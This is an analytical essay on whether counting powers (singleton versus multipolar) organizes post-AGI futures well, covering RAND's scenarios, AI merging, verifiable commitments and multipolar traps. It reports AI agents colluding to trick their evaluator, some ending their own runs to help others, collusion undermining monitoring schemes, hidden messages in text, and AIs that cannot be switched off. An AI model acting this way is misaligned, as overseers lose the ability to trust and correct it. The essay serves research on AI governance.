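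The two divisions also serve different purposes. Cold War scholars wanted to explain war between great powers, and could not agree even about that. Bostrom uses his division to organize everything that happens after superintelligence, including wages, population growth, the survival of human values and the settlement of space.

Very little of the older evidence helps with this question. Wayman found that wars were smaller when two states held most of the power, but he compared only worlds without a singleton, so we can't infer from his finding what would happen in a world with one. The restraint of the United States after 1991 is also poor evidence, because it had to answer to voters and consider nuclear-armed states. Some of the mechanisms may carry over better. For example, if several states with superintelligent AI depend on one another for security, they could drag each other into a war,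 as the allies of 1914 did.

### RAND's eight futures

A prominent recent set of scenarios from the RAND Corporation also has the number of powers, or something close to it, as its first variable. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) presents eight scenarios for American policymakers. The researchers reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and discussed them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. They then revised the set, choosing scenarios for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood.

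Their main axis is how centralized AGI development is, which they simplify to either several actors in a close race or one actor in the lead. They cross this axis with four geopolitical outcomes.

| | United States gains power | US adversaries gain power | Both lose power | AGI development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
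| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In The New '90s, for example, the American government takes direct control of AI development, and foreign competitors fall more than a year behind. In The Wild Frontier, chips and models spread so widely that states can no longer contain what companies, criminals and political radicals do with them. In The Corked Bottle, the United States and China sign a treaty to restrict development after a serious AI accident, but both quietly evade it. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears that it is falling behind for good and takes a drastic step, such as threatening Taiwan.

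RAND's researchers give two reasons for the axis. First, the people they interviewed regularly named centralization as a critical influence on the geopolitical outcome, though not the only one. Many of these experts expected a large number of AGI systems to be harder to govern than a few, and thought untrustworthy actors could get hold of some. Second, governments can influence how centralized development is, for instance through export controls on chips, rules about who may do AI research, and decisions to fund a few developers or many. This is a strong reason in a report to policymakers.

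The interviews are weaker support because Pavel and colleagues do not report how many of the 26 interviewees named centralization, and they had looked for people who write about technology and geopolitics. They also warn that because they spoke mainly to AI experts, the scenarios may share those experts' blind spots.

RAND also tried other axes. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) had sorted four earlier scenarios by who controls AI development: American companies, the American government, Chinese organizations, or an international consortium of governments and companies. The futures that the 26 interviewees saw differed mainly in whether anyone manages to govern AGI, and a single country or alliance taking control was just one of the ways to fail. RAND thus started from three different questions in about two years, which suggests that the subject does not require a particular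 main axis.

Pavel and colleagues at RAND also admit that their two axes are not fully independent. If training AI becomes cheap, more actors will be able to do it, which also makes it harder for the United States to dominate. Political decisions before and during development, such as whether to restrict chip sales, help determine how many actors there are. Under GO-Science's rule, the axes of a grid should not depend on each other in this way. The RAND researchers reasonably respond by discussing how the two might interact in each scenario, but readers can't treat the eight cells as equally natural combinations.

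The rows also don't reliably show how many powers there are at the end. The New '90s is unipolar only in the older sense, because China and other states survive as weaker competitors. Mushroom Cloud Computing is in the "one actor" row, although its plot depends on two nuclear powers, one of which fears the other's lead. Only The AGI Coup comes close to a singleton, because a coalition of AI systems ends up directing much of the world's policy. In the other row, Cold War 2 has two main rivals, and The Wild Frontier has more than anyone can keep track of. Waltz, like Deutsch and Singer, would have put these two in different groups.

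### What the grid leaves without a place

RAND's scheme has no separate category for the loss of human influence. It comes up mainly in The AGI Coup, where people give AI systems more and more authority until the systems can no longer be switched off. Pavel and colleagues add that people might also hand over authority voluntarily, for efficiency, even if the AI systems never work together against them. But a voluntary handover could happen just as easily in a world with several developers. Officials in every country of the democratic coalition might find that AI makes better decisions than they do, and leave more of the work to it each year.

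The columns hide the problem further because they measure the power of states. If AGI made the American government richer and stronger while ordinary Americans lost the bargaining power that came with their jobs and, later, most of their say in politics, this future would belong in a column where the United States gains power. Similarly, Authoritarian Advantage counts as a gain for China, though in that scenario the Chinese government uses AI to monitor its population and replaces low-skilled workers with loyal machines.

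Unequal gains have no fixed place either. Pavel and colleagues treat citizens' well-being and the labour market as related variables, and bring them in when they seem particularly important to a scenario. High unemployment weakens the United States in Authoritarian Advantage, for instance, while in The New '90s policymakers and companies find ways to manage the disruption. Two versions of The New '90s would go in the same cell even if every American received a share of the profits from AI in one and a few hundred shareholders kept nearly all of them in the other.

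Inequality between countries poses a similar difficulty. Pavel and colleagues consider a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries all gain power over the rest of the world. They fold it into the first two columns because, they argue, one side usually gains more than the other. But a reader in Brazil or Kenya might consider this the most important outcome.

These omissions are not mistakes in a report about American power, and Pavel and colleagues do not claim to cover every possible future. But someone who used the grid to think about humanity's future would leave out the same things.

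### Other schemes

CFG's five scenarios, which use the concentration of AI development as one of their two variables, also resemble RAND's. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, instead arranges the future as a tree of questions. The first questions are whether superintelligence is possible and whether humans will build it. If the takeoff is gradual, the next question is whether a global hegemon will emerge. Bess then asks whether the hegemon will be malevolent or benevolent or, if there is none, how humans will relate to the new machines.

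Both of the later questions make sense on either branch of this tree. People living under a hegemon would also have to work out how to relate to machines, and a group of several powers could be just as malevolent as a single one. So the tree doesn't save effort, as it could if each answer removed some of the later questions.

Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* draws on Aristotle's *Politics*, which classified governments by how many people rule and whether they rule for the common good or for themselves. Inoue applies this classification to Bostrom's two outcomes and adds an "ecosystem" in which many AI systems, people and companies depend on one another, an idea from Japanese research on AI alignment.

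| Scenario | Rulers | For the common good | For the rulers' own benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One | Monarchy or philosopher-king | Tyranny |
| Multipolar | Few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| Ecosystem | Many | Polity (good rule by the many) | Mob rule |

Inoue expects a singleton to be a philosopher-king if its developers align it with human values, and a tyrant if they fail. In the multipolar scenario, competition will probably push the rulers towards oligarchy, and Inoue considers the international cooperation needed for aristocracy highly improbable. Inoue finds the ecosystem the most promising of the three, because AI systems that need a stable network to reach their own goals would have good reason to preserve it. The ecosystem could still fail, for example if a fault in one AI spread to all the others.

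Inoue's definitions of the scenarios explain much of the favourable verdict on the ecosystem. Inoue defines the powers in the multipolar world as rivals and the members of the ecosystem as dependent on one another, so the ecosystem looks more cooperative. But a handful of powers might also depend on one another, and thousands of small ones might compete ruthlessly. Inoue's argument is about whether the powers need each other, which we cannot learn by counting them.

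## Counting powers when AI agents can copy, merge and bind one another

Counting powers requires knowing where one actor stops and the next begins. With states this is usually easy. Cold War scholars agreed that France and Britain were two states, even though they disagreed about which states were strong enough to be great powers. The boundaries between AI agents are much less clear because the agents are software. An owner can run a million copies of one agent. Two agents might replace themselves with a single successor, or make promises that each can check by reading the other's code.

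### An effective number of powers

Political scientists have a similar problem with parties. A parliament with two large parties and ten tiny ones contains twelve parties, but it works much like a two-party parliament. They therefore often calculate an effective number, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

N is 5 if five parties have equal shares of the seats, and 1 if one party has them all. We can use the same formula for powers if we measure each one's share of something that matters, such as computing capacity or military strength.

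Suppose three powers, A, B and C, have shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The squares add up to 0.34, so the effective number is about 2.9. If B and C merge, the shares are 0.4 and 0.6, and the number falls to about 1.9. If all three instead obey one shared goal, we could count them as a single actor, which makes the number 1, or as three actors who happen to agree, which leaves it at 2.9. We cannot use the formula to choose between these counts, because we have to decide which powers to count as one actor before we can work out the shares.

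The effective number can hide large differences, as can the top two powers' share in the Cold War studies. It is 1.9 both for four powers with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10% and for two powers with shares of 60 and 40%.

### Copies that serve rival owners

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can spread the huge cost of training a model over millions of instances. In the invented world where one company supplies its AI to five rival states, if each state runs 200,000 copies, the effective number of powers is 5 when we group the copies by owner and 1 when we group them by model.

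The right grouping depends on what the copies are trying to do. When a chess program plays against a copy of itself, the two have identical code but conflicting goals, because each tries to win for its own side. If the million instances serve their owners in this way, there are five powers, and they can still go to war. Hammond and colleagues stress that aligning every AI agent with its owner does not prevent conflict between owners whose interests diverge. But if the copies shared a goal unrelated to any owner's, and could act on it together, the five governments might not hold any real power.

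In an intermediate case, copies serve different owners but cooperate because they are so alike. The standard model of this is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below fit an example in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), with the first player's payoff listed before the second's.

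| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. If both defect for this reason, they get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

If your opponent is an exact copy of you in the same situation, it will choose whatever you choose. Some philosophers conclude that you should cooperate, since you will each get 2 if you cooperate and 1 if you defect. Others reply that your choice does not cause the copy's choice, so defecting still gets you more whatever the copy does. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) extends the idea to programs that are similar but not identical. Each program receives a number that measures how much the two differ, and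 it can cooperate if the difference is small enough.

Copies with rival owners would have different instructions and information, so their situations would not be identical. Experiments could test whether they would cooperate against their owners' wishes, and there is some worrying evidence about AI agents in general. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) cites reports by OpenAI and the evaluator METR on incidents involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The agents worked together to trick the system evaluating them, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. So agents will sometimes make sacrifices for a common goal that their evaluators did not want, but we don't know whether they would do the same for agents that belong to a hostile government.

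### Many agents that act as one

A group of different agents can also come to act as one. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that can together do what none can do alone. In their example, one agent takes on a financial report and asks a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth runs code to analyse the trends, and the first writes up the results.

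The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, give an economic reason to expect such networks. The best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialists and need some way to coordinate them. Their other reason was that individual models have uneven skills, which is a weaker argument now that single models have improved so much. The cost argument still holds as long as specialists stay cheaper.

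A patchwork would be hard to count because it might have thousands of owners, none of them in charge of the whole. It might also include people who do narrow jobs. Tomašev and colleagues think it could arrive gradually, with no clear moment when the network became an AGI. They suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters that exchange large amounts of information.

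These signs would show that a network is capable, but a power also has to be an actor with aims. Hammond and colleagues propose ascribing goals to a group when that helps predict its behaviour. For example, no single termite plans a mound, but assuming that the colony wants to build one predicts its behaviour well. Similarly, a social network's moderation bots might together push users towards certain political views, although each bot only filters posts or tries to keep people reading. Hammond and colleagues called this discussion speculative, and in early 2025 they knew of no case of advanced AI agents forming a collective agent. The agents that tricked their evaluator look like a step in that direction, but a group that cooperates on one task is still far from a power.

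### How two AIs could merge

Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about AI, Dai (2008) applied this choice to AIs. Trading partners have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides information from the other. A merger avoids some of these problems, but managers and staff in the new company may pursue their own aims. AIs might avoid that problem too, because they could build a third AI that maximizes a weighted average of their goals and give it everything they own. They would have to check the new AI only once, while building it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Dai suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

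If Dai is right, several powers could become one without conquest. Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can rewrite their own goals. They could all adopt the same combined goal if a trusted third party checked that each had done so. This process might stop at two groups, because they would have no third party left to trust.

The weighted average has a mathematical basis. Suppose we can describe each AI's goals by a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. The founders do not want their successor to choose an outcome if another would be better for one of them and no worse for the other. According to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, if the founders also agree on how likely everything is, they can get such a successor by having it maximize

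w × U(A) + (1 − w) × U(B),

where U(A) and U(B) are the founders' scores and w is a number between 0 and 1. The theorem does not determine w, so the founders have to bargain over it.

A standard rule for such bargains comes from the mathematician John Nash. Each side works out its fallback, the score it would get without a deal, for example after a war. The two then choose the plan that gives the largest product of their gains over their fallbacks. In this invented example, A is the stronger side, with a fallback of 5 compared with B's 2. They are considering four plans.

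| Plan | A's score | B's score | Product of gains | 4 × A's score + 3 × B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 9 | 4.4 | 4 × 2.4 = 9.6 | 49.2 |
| Plan 2 | 8 | 6 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 50 |
| Plan 3 | 7 | 7.1 | 2 × 5.1 = 10.2 | 49.3 |
| Plan 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 48 |

Nash's rule selects Plan 2, so the founders need weights that make their successor choose it. A ratio of 4 to 3 in A's favour does this, as the last column shows. With equal weights the successor would choose Plan 3, which Nash's rule would also select if both sides had a fallback of 5.

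A's advantage in a war thus gives it more say in the successor's goals. There is now only one power, but the weights it gives to A's and B's wishes still reflect the old balance of power. Counting powers doesn't show whether B's wishes matter a great deal or hardly at all. Either side can also improve its terms by threatening to make the other's fallback worse, so a peaceful merger may still reflect extortion. Economists have proposed other rules, which can lead to different plans and weights.

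The weights may also have to change after the merger. Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters* that fixed weights are inefficient if the founders disagree about the facts. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this before they see the cake.

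In effect, the robot starts by giving its two owners equal weight, then multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what the robot then sees. If the cake is red, the ratio becomes 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. If Alice also wins a second, independent disagreement of the same kind, it becomes 81 to 1. A merged AI could therefore start out serving two powers and end up serving almost only one of them, under terms both had agreed to.

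All of this assumes that an AI has a utility function others can read. The goals of present AI systems are spread across billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to extract them as a formula. Two AIs might still build a successor with compromise values, but checking that it was faithful to both would be harder. The handover is also risky, because one side could keep something back. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* adds that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it probably could not merge with one that doesn't. If merging brings large advantages, the AIs under human control could fall behind.

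### Promises that others can check

Agents that stay separate can still bind themselves. Hammond and colleagues define a commitment as a course of action that an actor cannot abandon, or can abandon only by accepting a significant loss. A commitment is credible if others believe the actor will carry it out. Software may sometimes be better than people at making credible commitments. For example, an AI could commit to erasing a secret after using it, while a person cannot forget on purpose.

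*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the clearest model of such promises. Two players face a prisoner's dilemma once. Each writes a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects.

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 2 (with the payoffs in the table above). If one player submits anything else, the texts no longer match, so the other player's program defects and the player who deviated gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only their own program, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The players cooperate even though they never meet again and do not care about each other.

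Tennenholtz also proved that some set of programs can make an equilibrium of any outcome the players can reach in which each gets at least as much as they could secure if all the others tried to punish them. Many of these outcomes are unfair. For instance, the programs could have the first player defect 40% of the time while the second always cooperates. The first player then expects 2.4 and the second 1.2, which is still better than the 1 the second would get by refusing.

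This gives both sides a reason to commit first to terms that favour themselves. If each side submits a program that accepts only an unequal deal in its own favour, the texts do not match and both sides get 1. Hammond and colleagues list such "commitment races", along with more effective blackmail, among the dangers of credible promises.

Tennenholtz's program is also fragile. If a programmer adds a comment to one copy, the two texts no longer match and the copies defect against each other. Later researchers looked for programs that respond to what the opponent will do instead of how its code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses mathematical logic to build programs that can cooperate with differently written opponents but never cooperate with one that defects. A simple program of this type searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and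 defects if it finds none.

Two such programs will cooperate, even though each is waiting for proof about the other. The logician Martin Löb proved that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then the system can prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both programs cooperate". If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. So by Löb's theorem the proof exists. Real programs can search only for proofs up to a certain length, but a version of the theorem covers them too if the limit is high enough.

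Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simpler method. His program cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and does what the opponent would do against it. The small chance of cooperating without simulating keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that a program that simulates its opponent responds the same way to any two opponents that behave alike, so adding a comment to the opponent's code makes no difference.

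In all these models, each program can read the other's code in full. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that get only partial information, such as the opponent's model family. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged as the more successful programs became more common. So the same agents might behave like rivals when they know little about each other and almost like one actor when they know a lot.

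Duclaux and colleagues treat this as a danger, because some safety methods rely on AI agents to check each other, and those methods fail if the agents collude. Collusion can also be secret, so an outside observer might count several competitors where there is one cartel. *Colosseum* (2026), a paper on auditing groups of agents for collusion, cites research on language models that divide markets between them and on models that hide messages in ordinary text.

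The evidence that AI agents can bind themselves is still mostly mathematical. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agents that read each other's code had no practical applications yet. An owner could also publish one program and run another, although cryptographic methods for proving which model produced an output may eventually help. Practice doesn't reliably make agents more cooperative. In a simple negotiation game cited by Hammond and colleagues, repeated play and self-criticism made language models bargain more aggressively.

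Commitments can also add a power to the count. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were dead or out of action. Other states could not simply overrule a small state that had a similar system and enough weapons, even if it had little of the world's computing capacity. If many states had such a system, the world would resemble Kaplan's unit veto system, but the effective number of powers calculated from computing shares would stay the same.

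### A treaty and a merger with the same result

Suppose B and C, each with a share of 0.3, merge into a successor that gives their goals equal weight. The successor builds factories, keeps weapons and makes offers to A. Now suppose B and C instead stay separate and sign a treaty. Each installs a program that uses its own resources exactly as the successor would have, and each checks the other's code. A would see the same factories and weapons and receive the same offers.

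| Relationship | Actors we might count | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C are independent | Three | 2.9 |
| B and C have merged | Two | 1.9 |
| B and C have a binding treaty | Three or two | 2.9 or 1.9 |
| All three obey one shared goal | Three or one | 2.9 or 1 |

The treaty and the merger differ only in what happens if something goes wrong. If the treaty has a flaw or does not cover something that happens, B and C can separate, and each will still have its own weapons. The merged AI has no separate parts to split into. We can therefore learn something from the count about how a world might break up, even when it doesn't help us understand how that world currently behaves. The count becomes less useful for this as the treaty becomes harder to leave, and useless if nobody can ever leave.

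The same ambiguity exists among states. England and Scotland shared a monarch from 1603 but kept separate parliaments until 1707. A historian might reasonably count them as one power when studying their foreign wars but would count two when studying their laws.

### What the singleton measures

In his broadest example of a singleton, Bostrom suggested that all sufficiently advanced cultures might come to accept the same basic values. Those values and everyone who held them would together be an "agency" in his broad sense, so the world would be a singleton without any merger or treaty.

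His other example, the self-enforcing moral code, might require its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough actors follow the code and can detect cheating, the rest do better by joining, so the code could spread to everyone without a ruler. If it were detailed enough, the result would be a singleton that might still contain a thousand governments, each with its own army.

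A set of goals may be the only thing such a singleton has just one of. Even shared goals may not be enough to make a singleton. Hammond and colleagues have a separate category, miscoordination, for agents that want the same thing but fail to work together, like two ambulance crews who rush to the same street and leave another without help. A world with convergent values could fail this way, and it would then not meet Bostrom's later definition, which requires a singleton to solve all major coordination problems. Powers with opposed values might meet that definition if they could bind themselves well enough.

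Bostrom's concept therefore seems to measure how well the world's actors coordinate, and the number of actors is only one influence on that. Coordination comes in degrees and varies by subject. Three powers might act like a single power on biological weapons, under an unbreakable ban, while still competing ruthlessly with one another for the resources of the asteroid belt.

### Does it matter that the edges are vague?

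A defender of counting powers can reply that nearly every useful category has vague edges. Competition authorities count the firms in a market even though some firms own shares in one another. Similarly, we can distinguish a world dictatorship from a dozen hostile states without knowing how to classify a world that shares a moral code. Bostrom could add that he deliberately made the concept of a singleton broad.

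This reply works as long as most cases are clear. We manage with "day" and "night" because twilight is short. Today's states are mostly clear cases too, since they cannot copy themselves and seldom merge. But if advanced AI agents routinely merge and sign treaties that nobody can break, unclear cases could become the norm, and two careful observers of the same world might count different numbers of powers. The number of powers would then do badly on the first test for a main axis, which is that observers should be able to agree on its value.

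Scenario writers can avoid some of the difficulty by saying what they are counting. They might ask how many actors could start a war on their own authority, or how many would keep separate armed forces if every agreement collapsed. In the world where a binding treaty requires B and C to act together, the first count is two and the second is three. A planner needs the first count to assess the risk of war next year and the second to prepare for the treaty's collapse.

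## Arguments that the number of powers decides how things turn out

Even where powers are easy to count, their number is a good main axis only if it makes a substantial difference to how people fare. The main argument that it does is that a single power can stop destructive competition. Two further arguments favour several powers: a civilization with one ruler may never recover if that ruler is bad, and if there are many AIs, some may be on our side.

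### A lake with a thousand owners

The best-known version of the argument about competition is the blogger Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch stands for what Alexander calls multipolar traps, in which competitors sacrifice something they all value and nobody ends up ahead. Bostrom expected a singleton to solve coordination problems of this kind.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, repeats its example of a thousand fish farms that share a lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if nobody filters it, nobody makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm uses one, they all earn $700. But an owner who disconnects the filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to the extra pollution, and so earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others then disconnect theirs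 too, and profits fall back to zero. A pact to use filters has the same weakness, because each owner does best by staying out while the rest comply.

Someone who owned all thousand farms would install the filters. That is the case for a single power, but a few owners might do equally well. A filter on one farm saves $1 at every farm on the lake, so an owner with more than 300 farms saves more than the filter costs. Three owners with about 333 farms each would therefore all install filters out of self-interest. Four owners with 250 farms each would not, and all of them would be ruined. If filters cost $600, even two owners with 500 farms each would not install them. The number of owners matters a great deal here, but at the original price the dividing line falls between three and four. A scheme that first separates one owner from several would group the clean lake with three owners with the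 dirty ones.

Arms races are harder to stop than pollution because weapons are meant to threaten the other side, and a race needs only two powers. But even two rivals may have selfish reasons to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can each develop superintelligence or pause, and puts the risk of a catastrophe, such as permanent loss of human control, at 15%. In one of the model's four "strategic worlds", both states find it rational to pause. This world covers a wider or narrower range of conditions depending on how much the winner of a race would gain and how uncertain the technology is. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. These arguments show that a race between two powers is not inevitable, though real governments may misjudge the risk or distrust each other too much to stop.

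Nintil objects more generally that people escape such traps all the time, because they are not entirely selfish and usually deal with each other more than once. When demand for cathode-ray tubes fell, for example, the manufacturers formed a cartel to reduce production in an orderly way instead of trying to drive each other out of business. Another of Alexander's examples is a society in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who objects. Nintil replies that somebody would complain over dinner to relatives, who would be unwilling to kill a family member, and the dissent would then spread from one group of friends to another.

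These are good replies about human society, but they rely on things that rival powers may lack. Hostile states do not trust each other the way relatives do. Some of Nintil's other solutions use enforceable contracts, but there is no court above the top powers to enforce them. The powers would need a substitute, such as promises that each side can check in the other's code. If such promises work, several powers can escape the trap too.

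### Competition that selects for the wrong things

Competition might also change what the competitors are like. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways this could go wrong without war or sudden disaster.

In the first scenario, people copy their minds onto computers, and these "uploads" find that buying a skill is cheaper than having it. An upload might hire one program to do arithmetic, another to handle language and eventually a third to make its personal decisions. Uploads that keep doing these things themselves gradually lose out to more efficient ones. The result could be an enormously productive economy in which nobody is conscious. In the second scenario, minds stay conscious, but the fittest are those that do dull work without a break, so humour, games, art and friendship disappear.

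Bostrom argued that the survival of these pleasures so far is little comfort, because our tastes suited our ancestors' lives and evolution has not had time to adjust them to modern conditions. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to every sperm bank he could, but hardly any men do. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so selection might work on them much faster. Bostrom doubted that art and play would survive as displays of fitness, like a peacock's tail, because uploads would not need to attract mates and could hire auditors to certify their abilities.

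Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, applies Alexander's version of this worry to populations of AIs. Because AIs can copy themselves quickly, their numbers might grow until each has barely enough resources to keep running, and they would lose any values that do not help them spread.

The number of powers matters when somebody tries to prevent this. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidize minds that still enjoy life, but its economy would grow more slowly than its rivals'. If two powers start out equal, and the one with this policy grows by 4% a year while the other grows by 5%, the slower power will be about fifty times richer after a century, but its share of their combined output will have fallen from 50% to 28%. After five centuries its share will be below 1%. A singleton could keep the policy forever because it has no rivals to fall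 behind. Bostrom therefore concluded that only a singleton could control evolution.

Whether the slower power in this example has suffered a disaster depends on whether it can keep what it has. Bostrom doubted that it could hold off a much larger rival indefinitely. He thought that even if it did, the faster power would use up unclaimed resources, such as those in space, that could have supported better lives. In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that good values might lose in the long run to "locust-like" values, which pursue growth and power for their own sake, even if humans had solved the technical problem of alignment. A commenter on the talk guessed that the future would lose about 20% of its value if agents with such values were left unchecked, but wanted serious precautions if space warfare did not sufficiently favour defenders.

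We also do not know whether competition selects against what we value. Bostrom said there was no strong reason for or against assuming that it does, and that he only wanted to undermine confidence in the opposite assumption. Carlsmith, in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, writes that we would need to know, among other things, how much of a handicap the various kinds of goodness are, how well minds smarter than ours would coordinate by default, and where our economy would go if nobody steered it. The case for a singleton is weak if goodness is only a slight handicap, or if intelligent rivals usually find a way to cooperate.

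### A lone power that goes bad

Alexander's remedy for Moloch is a "Gardener" who rules the entire universe and optimizes it for human values. He admits in the same essay that a world coordinated from above risks another Stalin, and calls the choice a really hard problem. Carlsmith's reading is that Alexander ultimately seems willing to take much of that risk.

Bostrom had warned in 2005 that any state can go bad, but if a singleton does, the whole civilization does too. In a world of many states, the damage is more limited. More successful states can overtake a badly run one or intervene in it, its people can leave, and foreign inventions may reach those who stay. Better societies elsewhere also serve as a model for reformers. East Germany, for example, lost millions of people to the West before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and many who remained could see another way of life on West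 German television. People under a bad singleton would have no other state to move to or use as a model.

Bostrom suggested that a good singleton could reduce this hazard by keeping a variety of societies within its borders. That would help if one region adopted a foolish economic policy, because it could learn from better policies elsewhere, but it would help much less if the central authority itself went bad, since that authority could abolish the variety.

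Bostrom also warned that creating a singleton might itself be dangerous, especially if one group tried to impose it on others that still had significant power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Aschenbrenner seems to assume that the United States could get superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war, and could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. Even if this worked, the American monopoly might empower a dictator at home. Bostrom thought that a singleton set up in advance might share wealth more equally than one created by an elite that had pulled ahead of everyone else, though both would count as one power.

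Having several powers protects the world only if each one's failures stay within its own territory. Suppose each power has a 5% chance of going bad in a given century, independently of the others. With ten powers, the chance that all of them go bad is about one in ten trillion. But if any bad power could destroy everyone, for instance with an engineered plague, the relevant risk is that at least one goes bad, which has a 40% chance. With a single power, the chance is 5% in either case. So ten powers could be vastly safer than a single power, or eight times as dangerous, depending on their weapons.

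### Ten AIs with a 10% chance each

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a similar argument about alignment in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem. In their scenario, the powers are AIs that seek power for themselves and eventually become superintelligent. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be friendly, and humanity will have some powerful advocates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that the world with many AIs is safer.

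The expected friendly share of AIs is 10% in both worlds, but the larger number replaces a small chance that all of them are friendly with near certainty that a tenth are. That is an improvement only if the AIs turn out differently from one another and a friendly tenth is enough to protect us.

If each of ten AIs independently has a 10% chance of being friendly, the chance that at least one is friendly is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But suppose all ten developers use the same training method, and it has a flaw that can make AIs learn to please their graders instead of helping people. If the flaw ruins either all ten AIs or none, the chance that at least one is friendly is still 10%.

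Reality is likely to be somewhere in between. We can describe it with a correlation r, which is 0 if the AIs are independent and 1 if they always turn out alike. If there are n AIs and each has probability p of being friendly, the variance of the friendly share (a measure of how unpredictable it is) is

p(1 − p) × [r + (1 − r)/n].

With p = 0.1 and ten independent AIs, the variance is 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009. The standard deviation is about 9 percentage points, so the friendly share will usually be fairly close to 10%. With r = 0.5, the variance is 0.09 × 0.55 = 0.0495, and the standard deviation is 22 points. A single AI has a standard deviation of 30 points, so most of the benefit of having ten AIs is gone.

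Adding more AIs barely helps, because a larger n shrinks only the second term in the brackets. With r = 0.5, a million AIs still have a standard deviation of 21 points, about the same as two independent AIs. Nobody knows the value of r, but it could be high if developers copy each other's methods and train on similar data.

Developers could lower the correlation by making their AIs more different. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that this might also make alignment harder, because a method that works on one design may fail on another. Making the AIs more different could still be worthwhile. Suppose one friendly AI is enough, and a single AI of the original kind has a 10% chance of being friendly. Ten fully independent AIs would then give humanity better odds as long as each had more than about a 1% chance of being friendly.

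### Would a friendly minority protect us?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write that humanity may survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs are friendly, but they do not say how many are needed. The next table shows how much that number matters. In the middle column, there is a 50% chance that all ten AIs turn out alike and a 50% chance that each is friendly or unfriendly independently of the others, which makes the correlation 0.5.

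| Friendly AIs needed, out of ten | Independent AIs | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| At least two | 26% | 18% | 10% |
| At least three | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| At least five | 0.2% | 5% | 10% |

A single AI would give humanity a 10% chance in every row. Ten independent AIs are much better than one if we need only one or two of them to be friendly, and much worse if we need five. Correlation between the AIs hurts in the first two rows but helps in the others, because a friendly majority is very unlikely unless the AIs turn out alike.

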